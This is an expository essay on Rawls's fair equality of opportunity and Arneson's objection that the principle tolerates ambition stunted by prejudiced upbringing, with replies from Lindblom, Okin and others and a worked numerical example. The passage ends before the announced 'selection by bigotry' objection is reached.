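# Rawlsian Equality of Opportunity and Its Critiques: Stunted Ambition and Selection by Bigotry

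## Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity

Fair equality of opportunity is the principle that people with equal native talent and equal ambition should have equal prospects of success, whatever their social origin. The American philosopher John Rawls made it part of his general theory of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999). Under that theory, a society must satisfy the principle before considering whether its income inequalities help the poor. The philosopher Richard Arneson makes two objections. He argues that a society could meet the principle even if a prejudiced upbringing had stunted some members' ambition, or if bigots chose who got its jobs, as long as their bigoted choices cancelled out. Computer scientists have since used the principle to derive a formula for judging algorithms, and both objections are relevant to that formula too.

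### Formal equality and the warrior society

Rawls was trying to improve on an older, weaker ideal, formal equality of opportunity, also called careers open to talents. Under formal equality, anyone may apply for an advantageous position, selectors judge the applications on merit, and the best-qualified applicant gets it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Equality of Opportunity*, Arneson associates the ideal with the end of guild privileges and of government posts reserved for the nobly born. It condemns giving a public post to a nephew and, less obviously, drawing lots for a job when the employer could have told the good candidates from the bad. It does not require a market economy. An autocracy could satisfy it if anyone could apply to be autocrat and the best-qualified applicant won, and so could a communist state that awarded party membership by competitive examination.

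Formal equality does not address how people become qualified. Philosophers still use an example from Bernard Williams's *The Idea of Equality* (1962). In an imaginary society, great prestige attaches to membership of a warrior class, whose duties require great physical strength. Warriors used to come only from certain wealthy families. Reformers then open membership to anyone who can win a contest. The wealthy families still supply virtually all the warriors, because the rest of the population is too poor to eat properly and therefore too weak to win. When the reformers protest, the wealthy reply that the contest is open, that "we exclude people for being weak", and that the poor just have the bad luck to be weak.

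Williams expected most people to find this reply feeble and even cynical. Everyone in the story knows that poverty causes undernourishment, which causes weakness, and supposes that the society could change the distribution of wealth, so calling the result bad luck is disingenuous. Williams concluded that a system falls short of equality of opportunity when some sections of society do worse in it because of a disadvantage that further reform could remove. He also had in mind the "eleven-plus", the examination that sorted English children into grammar schools, where success rose in direct proportion to social class. Suppose two eleven-year-olds sit the same paper, Smith from favourable conditions and Jones from unfavourable but curable ones. The examiners are then comparing Smith as good conditions have shaped him with Jones as bad conditions have shaped him. Williams proposed to count curable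 conditions as part of what society does to the boys, not as part of the boys themselves. He also asked whether this reasoning should extend even to heredity.

Arneson imagines the warrior society handing out food supplements, funding scholarships to military academies and sending a coach to every village. With enough of these reforms, the complaint that only the rich have a chance starts to seem unconvincing, and one might say that everyone now has a good enough opportunity to qualify. This view needs an account of what "good enough" means. Whatever the standard, wealthy parents can still pay for private fencing and jousting tutors, and families that own horses can still teach their children to ride. Rawls's principle is satisfied only when no such advantages remain.

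### Two principles in order of priority

Rawls reached his principles through a thought experiment in which free and rational people choose the basic terms of their society without knowing their class, social status, natural abilities or even their own idea of a good life. He called this situation the original position and their lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance. The terms they choose apply to what he called the basic structure, meaning the constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, including competitive markets, private property and the family. The principles therefore primarily concern how institutions shape people's whole lives, rather than how an employer should choose between applicants.

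Rawls argued that people behind the veil of ignorance would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same adequate scheme of basic liberties, such as free speech and the vote. The second governs social and economic inequalities and has two parts. In Rawls's late wording, quoted in *In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity* (Lindblom 2018), inequalities must attach to "offices and positions open to all" under fair equality of opportunity, and they must be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society". This last requirement, the difference principle, permits a surgeon to earn more than a porter only if the arrangement that pays surgeons more leaves the worst-off group better off than any alternative would.

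Rawls put these requirements in lexical order, meaning that each must be satisfied before the next is considered. The basic liberties come first, fair equality of opportunity next and the difference principle last. A society therefore may not curb free speech even if that is the only way to equalise prospects, or close the professions to the talented children of the poorest even if that is the only way to raise the incomes of the poorest. Rawls did allow an exception, but it depends on opportunity rather than money: an inequality of opportunity "must enhance the opportunities of those with the lesser opportunity". Whether fair opportunity should take priority over the incomes of the poor is disputed.

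Considering fair opportunity and the difference principle separately shows why Rawls paired them. Open careers with incomes left to the market form what he called the system of natural liberty. Adding fair opportunity but still leaving incomes to the market gives the "liberal conception", which addresses the accident of being born into a rich or poor family but not that of being born with scarce or common gifts. Open careers plus the difference principle make a "natural aristocracy", in which those on top owe something to those below. Rawls thought this brought *noblesse oblige* into a theory meant for democrats. His own view combines fair opportunity with the difference principle. As Lindblom describes it, fair opportunity deals with the social lottery and the difference principle with the natural one. Someone with a greater native gift for judging cases may rightly have a better chance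 of becoming a judge, and the difference principle then limits what judges can gain from it.

Rawls defends the principle mainly on grounds of self-respect rather than economics. Open competition on equal terms tends to put able people in the right jobs, but Lindblom treats this as a lucky by-product. Samuel Freeman, a prominent interpreter of Rawls, argues that people must be able to develop their capacities, whatever these are, to keep their self-respect as free and equal citizens. Rawls wrote that people shut out of good positions lose not only pay but also "the realization of self" that comes with skilled and devoted work. The concern with self-respect rests on an ideal of equal citizenship, in which members of a society recognise one another as equals and none inherits a lower rank.

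Rawls also argued that fair background conditions require fair opportunity. He wanted to be able to accept whatever distribution of income people's choices produced, on the ground that they had made those choices in a fair setting. Without fair opportunity, he wrote, distributive justice "could not be left to take care of itself". The economist James Buchanan, usually counted a libertarian, reached a related conclusion. In his 2013 lecture *Equality of Opportunity*, T. M. Scanlon explains that Buchanan thought one cannot ask people to abide by the rules of the only game in town unless they have had a fair chance to play it.

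### What the principle requires

Rawls stated the principle twice, with a small but important difference in wording. In section 12 of *A Theory of Justice*, which *Dilemmas of Rawlsian Opportunity* (Gomberg, 2010) quotes at length, he says that people "at the same level of talent and ability" who show "the same willingness to use them" should have "the same prospects of success", whatever "their initial place in the social system". Section 13 of *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001) keeps the conditions on talent and willingness but replaces the initial place in the social system with "their social class of origin", meaning the class in which people grow up until the age of reason.

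Native talent is a person's potential to develop skills, before upbringing and schooling have acted on it, as distinct from the skill an employer sees at an interview. A tall, quick, well-coordinated adult who has never played basketball may have great native talent for the game and still be the wrong choice for the team. Ambition, which Rawls calls "willingness", is how strongly a person wants a position and how hard they are disposed to work for it. Prospects of success are a person's chances, rather than actual results, in competitions for positions that bring superior benefits, considered over a whole life rather than a single application.

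Arneson illustrates the principle with another pair called Smith and Jones. Smith's parents are rich, educated and of a favoured ethnicity, while Jones's are poor, uneducated and of a disfavoured one. Suppose the two have the same native talent and develop the same ambition, to be scientists or Wall Street lawyers. Under fair equality of opportunity, they then have the same prospects of success. If one in five people like Smith succeeds, so does one in five people like Jones. The principle permits the other four in five to fail in each case.

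Meeting this condition would take far more than honest hiring. Well-off parents could pass on advantages only through their genes and by instilling ambition. If they paid for a good nursery and private tuition, public education would have to give the equivalent to other children with the same native talent. If some parents, rich or poor, were keener than others to see their children succeed, society would have to offset that too. Arneson points out in passing that, taken literally, the condition requires all children with the same talent and ambition to get as much help as the most helped child among them, even rich children whose parents do less for them.

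Arneson doubts that the principle requires the state to interfere in how parents raise their children. A government could in principle leave parents free to help their own children and compensate everyone else's, though the cost would be enormous and perhaps not worth paying. According to Scanlon, the state must either raise every child's education to the level the richest families buy, which looks very difficult, or limit what parents may do for their children, which looks unacceptable. Rawls conceded, in discussing the liberal conception, that a society can carry out the principle only imperfectly as long as some form of the family exists.

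### Why ambition counts

Rawls's principle lets ambition affect people's prospects, even though people do not choose their temperament. Leaving ambition out would give absurd results, as Arneson shows with two high-school students of equal talent. Sally wants to go to a selective college and works hard in her classes. Samantha does not much want to go and avoids the work. Sally gets in and Samantha does not. No reasonable idea of equal opportunity condemns this outcome, but a principle that ignored ambition would have to, because it would promise equal prospects to everyone of equal talent, including those who did not want the place. Rawls's principle therefore holds society responsible for the conditions in which people compete, and individuals responsible for how much they want the prize and how hard they try for it.

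On Scanlon's account, talent and willingness both count, but for unrelated reasons. Talent counts because a society has well-paid and powerful positions for a purpose, and that purpose calls for able people in them. Willingness counts because someone who had good conditions for developing a talent, and passed them up, has a weak complaint against those who did not. Scanlon holds that lack of willingness undermines a person's complaint only if that person was unwilling when placed in good enough conditions. This account is easily mistaken for a claim about desert, as if Sally's college place were a reward for virtue and Samantha were being punished for sloth. Scanlon warns against that reading, and also against a separate mistake he calls moralism, which is to justify an inequality by a moral failing in the person who lost out.

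Samantha's case is persuasive partly because it doesn't include her upbringing. If her family and teachers had told her for eighteen years that college was not for girls, the same facts about her schoolwork would look rather different. Arneson's first objection starts from this kind of upbringing.

### When do two people have the same native talent?

Talent, like ambition, is a troublesome term. Arneson illustrates the difficulty with a society of two people, again Smith and Jones, that can afford only one kind of school and must decide which to build. Jones would have the better earnings prospects under an intensive programme, and Smith would have the better prospects under a relaxed one.

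Suppose intensive schooling leads Jones to expect $60,000 a year and Smith $40,000, while relaxed schooling leads Smith to expect $50,000 and Jones $35,000. If Smith and Jones have the same native talent and the same ambition, each school violates the principle because it produces unequal prospects, and the principle gives no basis for choosing between the violations. But the capacity to respond to schooling looks like a talent, and theirs differ. On a strict definition, two people have the same native talent only if they would become equally skilled under every possible regime of schooling and upbringing. Smith and Jones would not, so the principle doesn't require their prospects to be equal, and it permits either school.

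The strict definition removes the contradiction, but it makes a principle that looked demanding require almost nothing. Hardly any two people would respond identically to every possible education, so hardly any two would have a claim to equal prospects. A society could run its schools entirely for the benefit of children who thrive under pressure and still truthfully say it had treated no two equally talented people differently. Outsiders also couldn't check whether two people were equally talented, because people's talents show only under the schooling they happen to get.

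Arneson's repair is what he calls a continuity requirement. If two people have similar capacities to develop skills through schooling, then the skills they end up with, and finally their competitive success, should not be too dissimilar. This seems sensible, and it brings back the comparisons that the strict definition ruled out. But Smith does better under one regime and Jones under the other, so whether their capacities count as similar depends on how one adds up the differences across regimes, and Arneson offers no measure. If they do count as similar, the requirement presumably favours the relaxed school, where the gap is $15,000 instead of $20,000, or some mixture of the two regimes, which is more guidance than the strict version gives.

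Other doubts concern the idea of native talent itself. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Equality of Opportunity*, which was written after Arneson's, observes that a pregnant woman too poor to eat well may bear a child whose potential has already suffered, so class affects "native" talent before birth. Gomberg suspects that the idea of general ability may not be meaningful, because we see that some people do philosophy well and redescribe this as a natural gift for philosophy. These doubts don't defeat the principle, since one can judge that Jones's school wasted children's potential without measuring that potential exactly. But they do mean that "the same native talent" is much more a theorist's stipulation than something a government could measure with a test.

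### Three readings

Interpreters also disagree about which influences on success Rawls meant to rule out. On the narrowest reading, which Arneson finds in the *Restatement*, the only one ruled out is the social and economic class into which a person is born. Among people with the same talent and ambition, those from each class should do equally well. This standard is fairly definite, although Rawls wavered between "social class", "income class" and "sectors of society", but it permits many other unequal advantages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a society that has equalised its public schools and in which a few families, spread at random across all classes, invest heavily in their own children. Those children gain a large advantage, which the narrow reading permits because it is unrelated to class. This seems arbitrary, because if a child's start in life should not settle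 the competition, an equally able neighbour with less zealous parents has as good a complaint as a poor child.

There is also some evidence that Rawls did not mean the principle to apply only to class of origin. As Lindblom notes, Rawls wrote in the *Restatement* that when the burden of bearing and raising children falls more heavily on women, this undermines fair equality of opportunity. A principle about class of origin alone could hardly imply this, because brothers and sisters come from the same class.

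Arneson adopts a broader reading, on which people with the same native talent and the same ambition must have the same prospects, and nothing else may make a difference. The principle therefore excludes the influence of class, race, sex and parental zeal alike, rather than singling out class. Arneson calls the result "a perfect meritocracy, if you will". He does not insist that Rawls had this in mind, but he finds it the more interesting and controversial doctrine, and the one relevant to present worries about social mobility.

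Freeman denies that Rawls required equal chances for the equally endowed. On his reading, everyone, and above all the disadvantaged, should have adequate resources and a fair chance to develop their talents. Arneson objects that this "looks like weak tea" because it does not specify how much opportunity is enough. The objection is fair, but Freeman's reading fits Rawls's grounds for the principle better than Arneson allows. People can keep their self-respect and their standing as citizens without having exactly the same odds of a judgeship as every equally gifted rival, but they can hardly do so if nobody ever taught them to read.

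Scanlon has tried to show that giving everyone "enough" education could still bring their chances close to equal. He compares education to medical care, where the state owes everyone a sufficient level and nobody has a complaint if others buy more. The comparison seems to fail because, in a competition, the extra education one family buys lowers another child's chances. Scanlon answers that selectors should choose candidates by their promise. When he reads applications to graduate programmes in philosophy, he often thinks he can tell that a candidate who knows less than another will become the better philosopher. If selectors could always do this, extra polish would give no advantage, and enough education for everyone would suffice. This is a large assumption, and Scanlon acknowledges that it may be false. Where selectors cannot see past polish, the level that counts as "enough" rises towards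 whatever the richest parents pay for.

### Class in a just society

Gomberg argues that Rawls thought a child's class would still matter in a society that met his principle, though all three readings might suggest otherwise. In *A Theory of Justice* Rawls wrote that the basic structure favours some starting places over others, and he called the resulting inequalities deep and "presumably inevitable". In the *Restatement* he listed class of origin, along with native endowment and luck, among the contingencies that deeply affect people's prospects even in a well-ordered society. This seems to directly contradict his own principle.

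Gomberg resolves it by noting that Rawls nearly always required equal prospects only for those "similarly motivated and endowed". If growing up in a lower class tends to weaken motivation, equally motivated people can have equal prospects even though the classes do not. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred children from rich families and a hundred from poor ones are all equally talented. Sixty of the rich children and thirty of the poor ones grow up ambitious. Half of the ambitious children in each group succeed, and none of the others do. Class makes no difference among children of the same talent and ambition, so the principle is satisfied. Yet thirty of the rich children succeed and only fifteen of the poor, which means that being born rich doubles a talented child's chances.

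Gomberg considers two explanations of why class would affect motivation in a just society. The first is that poor children might see less reward for effort around them, but Rawls could not accept this, since it traces unequal motivation to prospects that were already unequal. A less objectionable explanation is that children model themselves on their parents. When good positions are scarce, the slight difference between having a manual worker and having an intellectual as a role model may decide who keeps competing. Gomberg also thinks that Rawls was right, given his assumptions, not to demand more. To make life prospects wholly independent of class, a state would have to stop parents from spending money and time on their children, which violates the parents' liberty. If public schooling somehow cancelled whatever parents did, the higher incomes that the difference principle allows would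 motivate people much less, because people seek them largely for their children's sake. Gomberg himself rejects these assumptions, beginning with the division of work into skilled jobs for a few and routine jobs for the rest.

This reading of Rawls is a reconstruction, and Gomberg admits that Rawls probably never worked out the reconciliation himself. In a 1967 article, Rawls said that by equality of opportunity he did not mean equal expectations between classes, but he left that sentence out when he reused the passage in *A Theory of Justice*. Gomberg thinks Rawls had become uneasy about the wording without changing his mind, though one could as easily suppose that he had changed it.

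These differences matter because each of Arneson's objections depends on a particular version of the principle. Both rely on his reading, under which people of equal native talent and equal ambition have equal chances. The objection from selection by bigotry also depends on taking the principle without formal equality of opportunity. It also requires that a person's prospects can be added up over a lifetime, so that opportunities denied in one place can offset opportunities gained in another.

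The objection from stunted ambition applies to any reading on which the principle takes people's ambitions as given. It therefore works against the class-only reading as well, at least where the harmful upbringing affects girls in every class alike. It is much weaker against Freeman's reading, since a girl who has learned that careers are for boys has arguably not had a fair chance to develop her talents. Rawls's readers disagree about whether he did take ambitions as given, sometimes over the same sentence. In section 12 he remarks that even the willingness to make an effort depends on "happy family and social circumstances". Gomberg reads this as a fact that Rawls was willing to accept, while Scanlon reads it as a condition on the principle itself, so that fair equality of opportunity does not yet exist where bad circumstances have kept people from trying.

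## The objection from stunted ambition

Arneson argues in *Against Rawlsian Equality of Opportunity* (1999) that Rawls's principle is too weak, because a society can satisfy it while prejudice keeps half its members from ever wanting a good job. He also objects that the principle condemns some harmless discrimination and favours the talented over the badly off.

Arneson describes a society where men and women with the same native talent and the same ambition have the same prospects. But everyone there has learned that it is "inappropriate, unladylike" for women to aspire to many of the better positions. Only men come to want these positions, so only men hold them, even though no employer turns a qualified woman away. In the passage Lindblom quotes, Arneson objects that upbringing has influenced people's ambitions unfairly.

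### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A society satisfies fair equality of opportunity if people with the same native talent and the same ambition have the same prospects of success.
2. Prejudice in upbringing can lower one group's ambition in a society that satisfies this condition.
3. A society where prejudice has lowered one group's ambition does not have genuine equality of opportunity.
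4. Therefore a society can satisfy Rawls's principle without having genuine equality of opportunity, and the principle is too weak.

The first premise is Rawls's own condition. Neither of his statements of it specifies how people must have come by their willingness.

The second premise is easy to accept, but it applies only when prejudice works through ambition alone. Suppose teachers who think law unladylike also give girls worse lessons. The few girls who still want to be lawyers will end up less skilled than equally talented and ambitious boys, and the society will violate Rawls's principle. Real prejudice probably harms both ambition and training, so most societies that stunt girls' ambition already violate the principle. Arneson needs only the possibility that prejudice could stunt ambition without harming training. If a government improved the lessons but let teachers keep telling girls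 that law is unladylike, Rawls's principle would give it no reason to do more.

The third premise is the argument's main moral claim. Arneson supports it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with an example of four equally talented young people. Sam and Ben become lawyers and doctors, while Sally and Samantha, who are far less ambitious, become homemakers and check-out clerks. A rigid upbringing instilled ambition in the boys and quashed it in the girls. Few people would object if the women had simply turned out to want other things, but Arneson concludes that their upbringing denied them a fair opportunity to develop the ambition that Sam and Ben were lucky enough to acquire.

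One might object that Sally had the opportunity to become a lawyer and did not take it, since she could have become one if she had wanted to. This is a legitimate sense of "opportunity", but the wealthy families in Williams's warrior society relied on it too. If a society is responsible for the physical weakness it produces, it is hard to see why it is not also responsible for the weak ambition it produces.

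Rawls already accepts this reasoning about skill, which is why his principle compares people by native talent. But it compares them by the ambition they have after parents, teachers and neighbours have shaped it for eighteen years. The objection is, in effect, that the principle corrects for the influence of upbringing on what people can do but not on what they want.

### A worked example

In a constructed example, a society has 400 highly talented men and 400 highly talented women. Boys grow up hearing that law is a fine career, while girls hear that it is no career for a lady. The ambition to practise law forms in 320 of the men and 80 of the women. The law firms are scrupulously fair, and half of the aspiring lawyers in each group succeed.

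| | Talented men | Talented women |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 400 | 400 |
| Form the ambition to practise law | 320 | 80 |
| Become lawyers | 160 | 40 |
| Success rate among the ambitious | 50% | 50% |
| Success rate among all the talented | 40% | 10% |

An ambitious woman has the same chance of becoming a lawyer as an equally talented and ambitious man, and people of either sex who lack the ambition have no chance, so the society satisfies Rawls's principle. Yet a talented man is four times as likely to become a lawyer as a talented woman, because 80% of talented men form the ambition and only 20% of talented women do. The entire difference arises when ambitions form, so someone who checked only the law firms' hiring records would find nothing wrong.

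The arithmetic is the same as in Gomberg's account of class. Gomberg used the point to make Rawls consistent, but Arneson uses it as an objection. Moving from class to sex makes the objection more persuasive, because Gomberg's account doesn't require anyone to tell poor children that law is not for them.

Fairer hiring cannot close the gap. Even if the firms hired all 80 ambitious women, only 20% of talented women would become lawyers. The number of posts is fixed at 200, so the other 120 would go to men, and 30% of talented men would become lawyers. Equally ambitious men and women would then have very unequal chances, so the society would now violate Rawls's principle, and talented women would still be less likely than talented men to become lawyers.

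The reform has to come earlier. Suppose the society stops discouraging girls, and 320 talented women come to want a legal career, as 320 men do. There are now 640 candidates for the 200 posts. If the firms remain fair, 100 men and 100 women succeed, which is 25% of each group. An ambitious man's chance falls from one in two to less than one in three. The old upbringing had therefore protected ambitious men from competition and given them sixty more posts, even though no firm favoured them. This strengthens the third premise, since it makes the women's lack of ambition more than a private matter of taste.

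### Arneson's amendment

Arneson proposed adding a requirement to Rawls's that the education and socialisation that form people's ambitions should be "unmarred by bigotry and unfairness". The society in the example satisfies Rawls's requirement but not Arneson's.

Arneson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a slightly different version, in which a society violates the modified principle if one of two equally talented people has worse prospects because prejudicial or discriminatory socialisation has reduced her ambition. The 1999 version tests the process of socialisation, and the later one tests its effects. Suppose teachers at a school tell girls every week that law is unladylike, but the girls ignore them and apply to law school in the same numbers as the boys. The school fails the 1999 test, because bigotry has marred the process, but passes the later one. A government could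 also pass the later test by counteracting prejudice it couldn't remove, for instance by sending women judges to talk to the girls.

The later version seems better as a principle of opportunity, since the girls who took no notice have lost no opportunities, though they have a different kind of complaint. But it is harder to apply, because it requires showing that prejudice caused the low ambition. In the example, nobody can say which of the 320 women without legal ambitions would have had them after a different childhood.

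Either version would be very demanding for a government. According to Arneson, it would have to stop parents and other guardians from distorting children's ambitions, or adopt policies that entirely offset that distortion. It would also have to deal with diffuse influences that no one person controls. For example, a girl whose family never mentions law may still grow up in a town where every lawyer is a man. Rawls's original principle was already expensive, but a state could try to satisfy it by paying for schools and tutors, whereas money alone will not give a child an ambition that her parents, friends and religion all discourage.

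Arneson admitted in 1999 that he had done little more than label the problem. The amendment uses the word "unfairness", so it cannot explain which influences on ambition are unfair. Arneson also does not finally rest his own view on the amended principle. He favours giving priority to improvements for the worse off, and, as Lindblom observes, he accepts that a society following this view would stunt women's ambition if doing so served the least advantaged. This is awkward for someone who charges Rawls with overlooking stunted ambition, but it does not affect the argument. Anyone who accepts the three premises has to accept the conclusion, even if they think Arneson's alternative is worse than Rawls's principle.

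### Lindblom's reply

Lindblom denies that Rawls's principle has this gap. He asks how the people in Arneson's society can both have and lack equal opportunities, and concludes that Arneson must be taking the principle to cover the design of institutions but not socialisation. If the principle also covers socialisation, Arneson's society violates it, and the principle already includes what Arneson offers as an amendment.

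In the worked example, opportunities are equal among people who are alike in talent and ambition, at 50% each, but unequal among people who are alike only in talent, at 40% and 10%. This suggests a simpler solution to the puzzle, in which Arneson relies only on the fact that Rawls's formula compares people of equal ambition and doesn't have to assume that Rawls ignored socialisation.

Lindblom also has textual evidence. Rawls wrote that there was no more reason to let the distribution of income and wealth be settled by natural assets "than by historical and social fortune". Being born a girl in a society that discourages girls is clearly bad social fortune, and on Lindblom's reading fair equality of opportunity is meant to deal with such fortune. This is good evidence of what Rawls wanted the principle to do. But Arneson charges that the principle fails to do what a principle of equal opportunity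 should, and evidence of Rawls's intentions doesn't answer that charge.

Rawls also argued that the basic structure is the subject of justice because its effects on "citizens' aims, aspirations, and character", as well as on their opportunities, are pervasive and begin at birth. Lindblom infers that stunted ambition should be a high priority for Rawls's theory. This is plausible for the theory as a whole, which also includes the basic liberties and the ideal of equal citizenship, but less clear for fair equality of opportunity in particular. If another part of the theory condemns the upbringing in Arneson's society, Rawls has a defence, but the principle of fair equality of opportunity is still too weak.

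Lindblom's most specific evidence is Rawls's remark that women's heavier share of childcare undermines fair opportunity. Given passages like this, Lindblom finds it very difficult to believe that Rawls missed Arneson's problem. But the burden of childcare can damage women's prospects in two ways. A lawyer who leaves the office at five to collect her children may lose a partnership to a man who is no more talented or ambitious but whose wife collects theirs. This violates the principle as Rawls worded it, even if we ignore how ambitions form. A girl may also give up on law at fifteen because she expects to have to collect the children. Only the girl's case would show that the principle covers stunted ambition, and Rawls does not distinguish between the two cases in his remark.

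Lindblom also borrows the term "prototalent", meaning potential talent, from Arneson's later article *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?* (2006), where Arneson suggests that prototalent is Rawls's real concern. Lindblom takes the principle to govern how a society turns this potential into actual talent. The term clarifies what Rawls meant by talent but helps less with ambition. If prototalent is only the potential to become skilled, people with equal prototalent can still form very different ambitions, and the objection stands. If it also includes the potential to become ambitious, then equal prospects for equal prototalent would mean ignoring how hard people actually try, which Rawls's condition on willingness is meant to prevent.

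### Okin and Rawls on the family

Families do much to shape children's ambitions, and long before Lindblom wrote, feminist philosophers were asking whether Rawls's principles apply to families. Arneson's encyclopedia entry refers readers to one of these philosophers, Susan Moller Okin, on stunted ambition. *Justice and Gender* (Okin 2004), an article she was finishing when she died, gives her account of the dispute with Rawls.

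*A Theory of Justice* includes the monogamous family in the basic structure. Rawls then explains at length how his principles would shape constitutions, legislatures, markets and taxes, but not how they would shape families. He returns to the family when he describes how children acquire a sense of justice, and there he simply writes "given that family institutions are just". Okin thought he assumed this because he saw no injustice in the traditional family, where women do most of the unpaid work.

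Okin built on earlier critics. Jane English had noticed that Rawls made the people behind the veil of ignorance heads of families, which hid whatever happened inside the family. If every household gained from having the people who bear children also raise them, the heads of families would approve, even if the child-rearers had to give up their careers. Deborah Kearns had asked in 1983 how children could develop a sense of justice in an unjust institution. Okin agreed with both, but she thought Rawls's method could serve feminists well, because people who don't know their own sex have good reason to care who does the housework.

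Okin used the word "gender" for the way a society turns sexual difference into an institution. Its causes, she argued, include the toys people give to girls and boys, women doing nearly all infant care, the way people speak, and religious belief. These are the diffuse influences that make Arneson's amendment so demanding. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare on Okin's 1989 book, *Justice, Gender, and the Family*, list her claim that injustice between the sexes undermines equality of opportunity for women and for children of both sexes.

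In her book, Okin proposed two kinds of policy. The first would help men and women share paid and unpaid work equally, through subsidised childcare, flexible hours, parental leave for either parent and firm laws against discrimination. The second would protect people who still chose to do most of the unpaid work, by splitting the earner's pay equally between the spouses and giving both households the same standard of living after a divorce. The first kind might raise girls' ambition, since a girl whose father does half the childcare has less reason to think a career will be impossible for her. The second would make it safer not to have a career but leave ambition roughly unchanged.

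Rawls replied in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). He called it a misconception that the principles of justice do not apply to the family, and wrote that if the private sphere is taken to be exempt from justice, "then there is no such thing". But he held that the principles apply directly only to the basic structure, and constrain the internal life of the associations within it from outside. A state does not require a church to elect its bishops, but it guarantees that members may leave. Similarly, the state guarantees wives the same rights and opportunities as their husbands and forbids parents to abuse or neglect their children, without telling families how to divide love and chores. Rawls added that if the main cause of women's inequality is that they do more of the childcare, society must either equalise the shares or compensate women. He mentioned with approval the proposal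 that a wife who raises the children should be entitled to half her husband's income.

Okin welcomed the practical suggestions but objected to the distinction. She argued that a family is not much like a church or a university, because nobody chooses the family they are born into, and leaving a marriage is harder than changing jobs. Rawls himself had defined basic institutions as those that shape the kinds of persons citizens "are and aspire to be", and families do this more than almost any other institution. Rawls asserted that "we wouldn't want" principles of distributive justice to regulate family life from within, and Okin ends her article by asking why not.

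Some later defenders of Rawls have tried to keep his distinction and meet Okin's concern. *Political Liberalism, Ethos Justice, and Gender Equality* separates "legitimacy justice", which governs the legally coercive structure of society, from "ethos justice", which governs how citizens treat each other when the law is not forcing them. One could then call it unjust to teach a daughter that ambition is unladylike and still not want the law to prevent it. That is a reasonable view of the parents' conduct, but it places the injustice outside the principles for the coercive structure. If fair equality of opportunity is one of those principles, it does not apply to the daughter's case.

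### Does the reply interpret the principle or replace it?

Rawls's answer to the feminists is hard to reconcile with Lindblom's reading. In *Public Reason Revisited* he writes, "These principles do not inform us how to raise our children". He adds that parents should follow some conception of fairness towards their children, but that within limits political principles do not prescribe it. The amendment, by contrast, sets a standard for upbringing, and Arneson thinks a state would have to enforce it on parents or undo the effects when they fail to meet it.

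Rawls also discusses a case close to Arneson's, in which a couple divide their work in the traditional way because of their religion. He writes that a just society may have to allow this, provided the division is "fully voluntary and does not result from or lead to injustice". He counts it as voluntary if the couple adopt it because of their religion, and not because discrimination elsewhere makes it cheaper for the wife to stay at home. If the division of labour in families is fully voluntary in this sense, there is reason to think that society realises fair equality of opportunity for both sexes.

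Suppose the 320 talented women in the example have no ambition to practice law because of their religious upbringing. By Rawls's test their choice is voluntary, since no employer has discriminated against them and no law holds them to their faith. His proviso about injustice could still rule the arrangement out if teaching girls that law is unladylike counts as an injustice. Arneson raised this question, and Rawls's essay does not settle it. Martha Nussbaum, who defended Rawls against Okin on religious toleration, distinguished doctrines that deny women equal citizenship from doctrines that rank the sexes unequally in other respects. Teaching that careers are unladylike does not deny women the vote, so on Nussbaum's reading a just state would presumably have to tolerate a religion that teaches it. Okin thought this distinction was illusory, because people who regard women as lesser beings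 will not take them seriously as candidates for office.

Rawls's view of class is another difficulty for Lindblom. If Gomberg is right, Rawls accepted that growing up in a lower class would weaken some children's motivation even in a just society. Rawls's ideal society would then be unjust by his own standard if the principle forbade every social influence that lowers ambition. Lindblom can avoid this result by relying on equal citizenship, which he regards as the core of the principle. An ideology that keeps women out of the good positions marks them as a lower rank of citizen, but a manual worker's son who drifts into manual work because his father did it is not marked in this way. On this reading, the principle condemns the ideology and may permit the father's influence.

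This seems to me a coherent principle, and probably a better one than Rawls wrote down.

Its content, though, comes from Rawls's ideal of citizenship, not from his statement of the principle. As stated, the principle compares people with the same willingness, and the society in the example satisfies it. Lindblom has shown that a follower of Rawls has good reasons to accept Arneson's amendment, but not that the amendment is unnecessary.

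The veil of ignorance provides one such reason. Suppose people behind it know that they will be highly talented members of the society in the example but do not know their sex. Under the old upbringing, they will have a 40% chance of becoming lawyers if they are men and 10% if they are women. After the reform, they will have a 25% chance either way. The average chance is the same, because there are still 200 posts for 800 people. But Rawls's choosers care most about the worst position they might end up in, so they would prefer the reform. They therefore have reason to add a clause about upbringing to a principle that treats the two societies as equally good.

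Anyone who adopts Rawls's whole theory can therefore condemn stunted ambition, but the formula alone gives no grounds for doing so, because it compares only the prospects of equally talented and equally ambitious people.

### Are people responsible for their ambitions?

A defender of the formula might accept all this but deny that it is a fault, arguing that people are responsible for their ambitions however they came by them, so society owes nothing to a woman who does not want to be a lawyer. In *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*, Arneson describes a similar idea in Rawls, that each person can affirm or revise their own conception of a good life and that society need not compensate them for the consequences of holding it.

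The defence has some appeal. Every ambition has outside causes, and the ambitious men in the example also got theirs from parents and teachers. If outside causes cancelled responsibility, nobody would be responsible for any ambition, and an idle student would have the same claim to a college place as a hard-working one. It can also be insulting to tell a contented homemaker that her wishes are a product of prejudice.

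But as Arneson summarises the Rawlsian idea, society must first provide a fair share of opportunities and resources, which corrects to some extent for the lotteries of birth and upbringing. Individuals are then responsible for what they make of their share. The defence appeals to this responsibility to excuse society's failure to provide a fair share, but Arneson disputes that the women have had one.

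Rawls also doubted that people should get credit for effort. He wrote that the effort people are willing to make depends on their abilities and "the alternatives open to him", and that there seems to be no way to discount for the better luck of the well endowed. Arneson interprets this as a point about knowledge. What people are responsible for is so mixed up with what they are not that public institutions cannot reliably separate the two. Rawls was arguing against rewarding desert, which is a separate matter from letting ambition count. Still, since he thought institutions could not tell effort from luck, he would be unlikely to support the claim that people are responsible for their ambitions regardless of luck.

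Arneson considers a more moderate version of Rawls's theory, in which people are fully responsible for their choices, and for any further influences on their values, after a "canonical moment", the onset of adulthood. This is more plausible than responsibility from birth, but it does not help the formula much. The girls in the example learned that law was unladylike long before they were adults, so their lack of ambition is part of the circumstances in which they reached adulthood.

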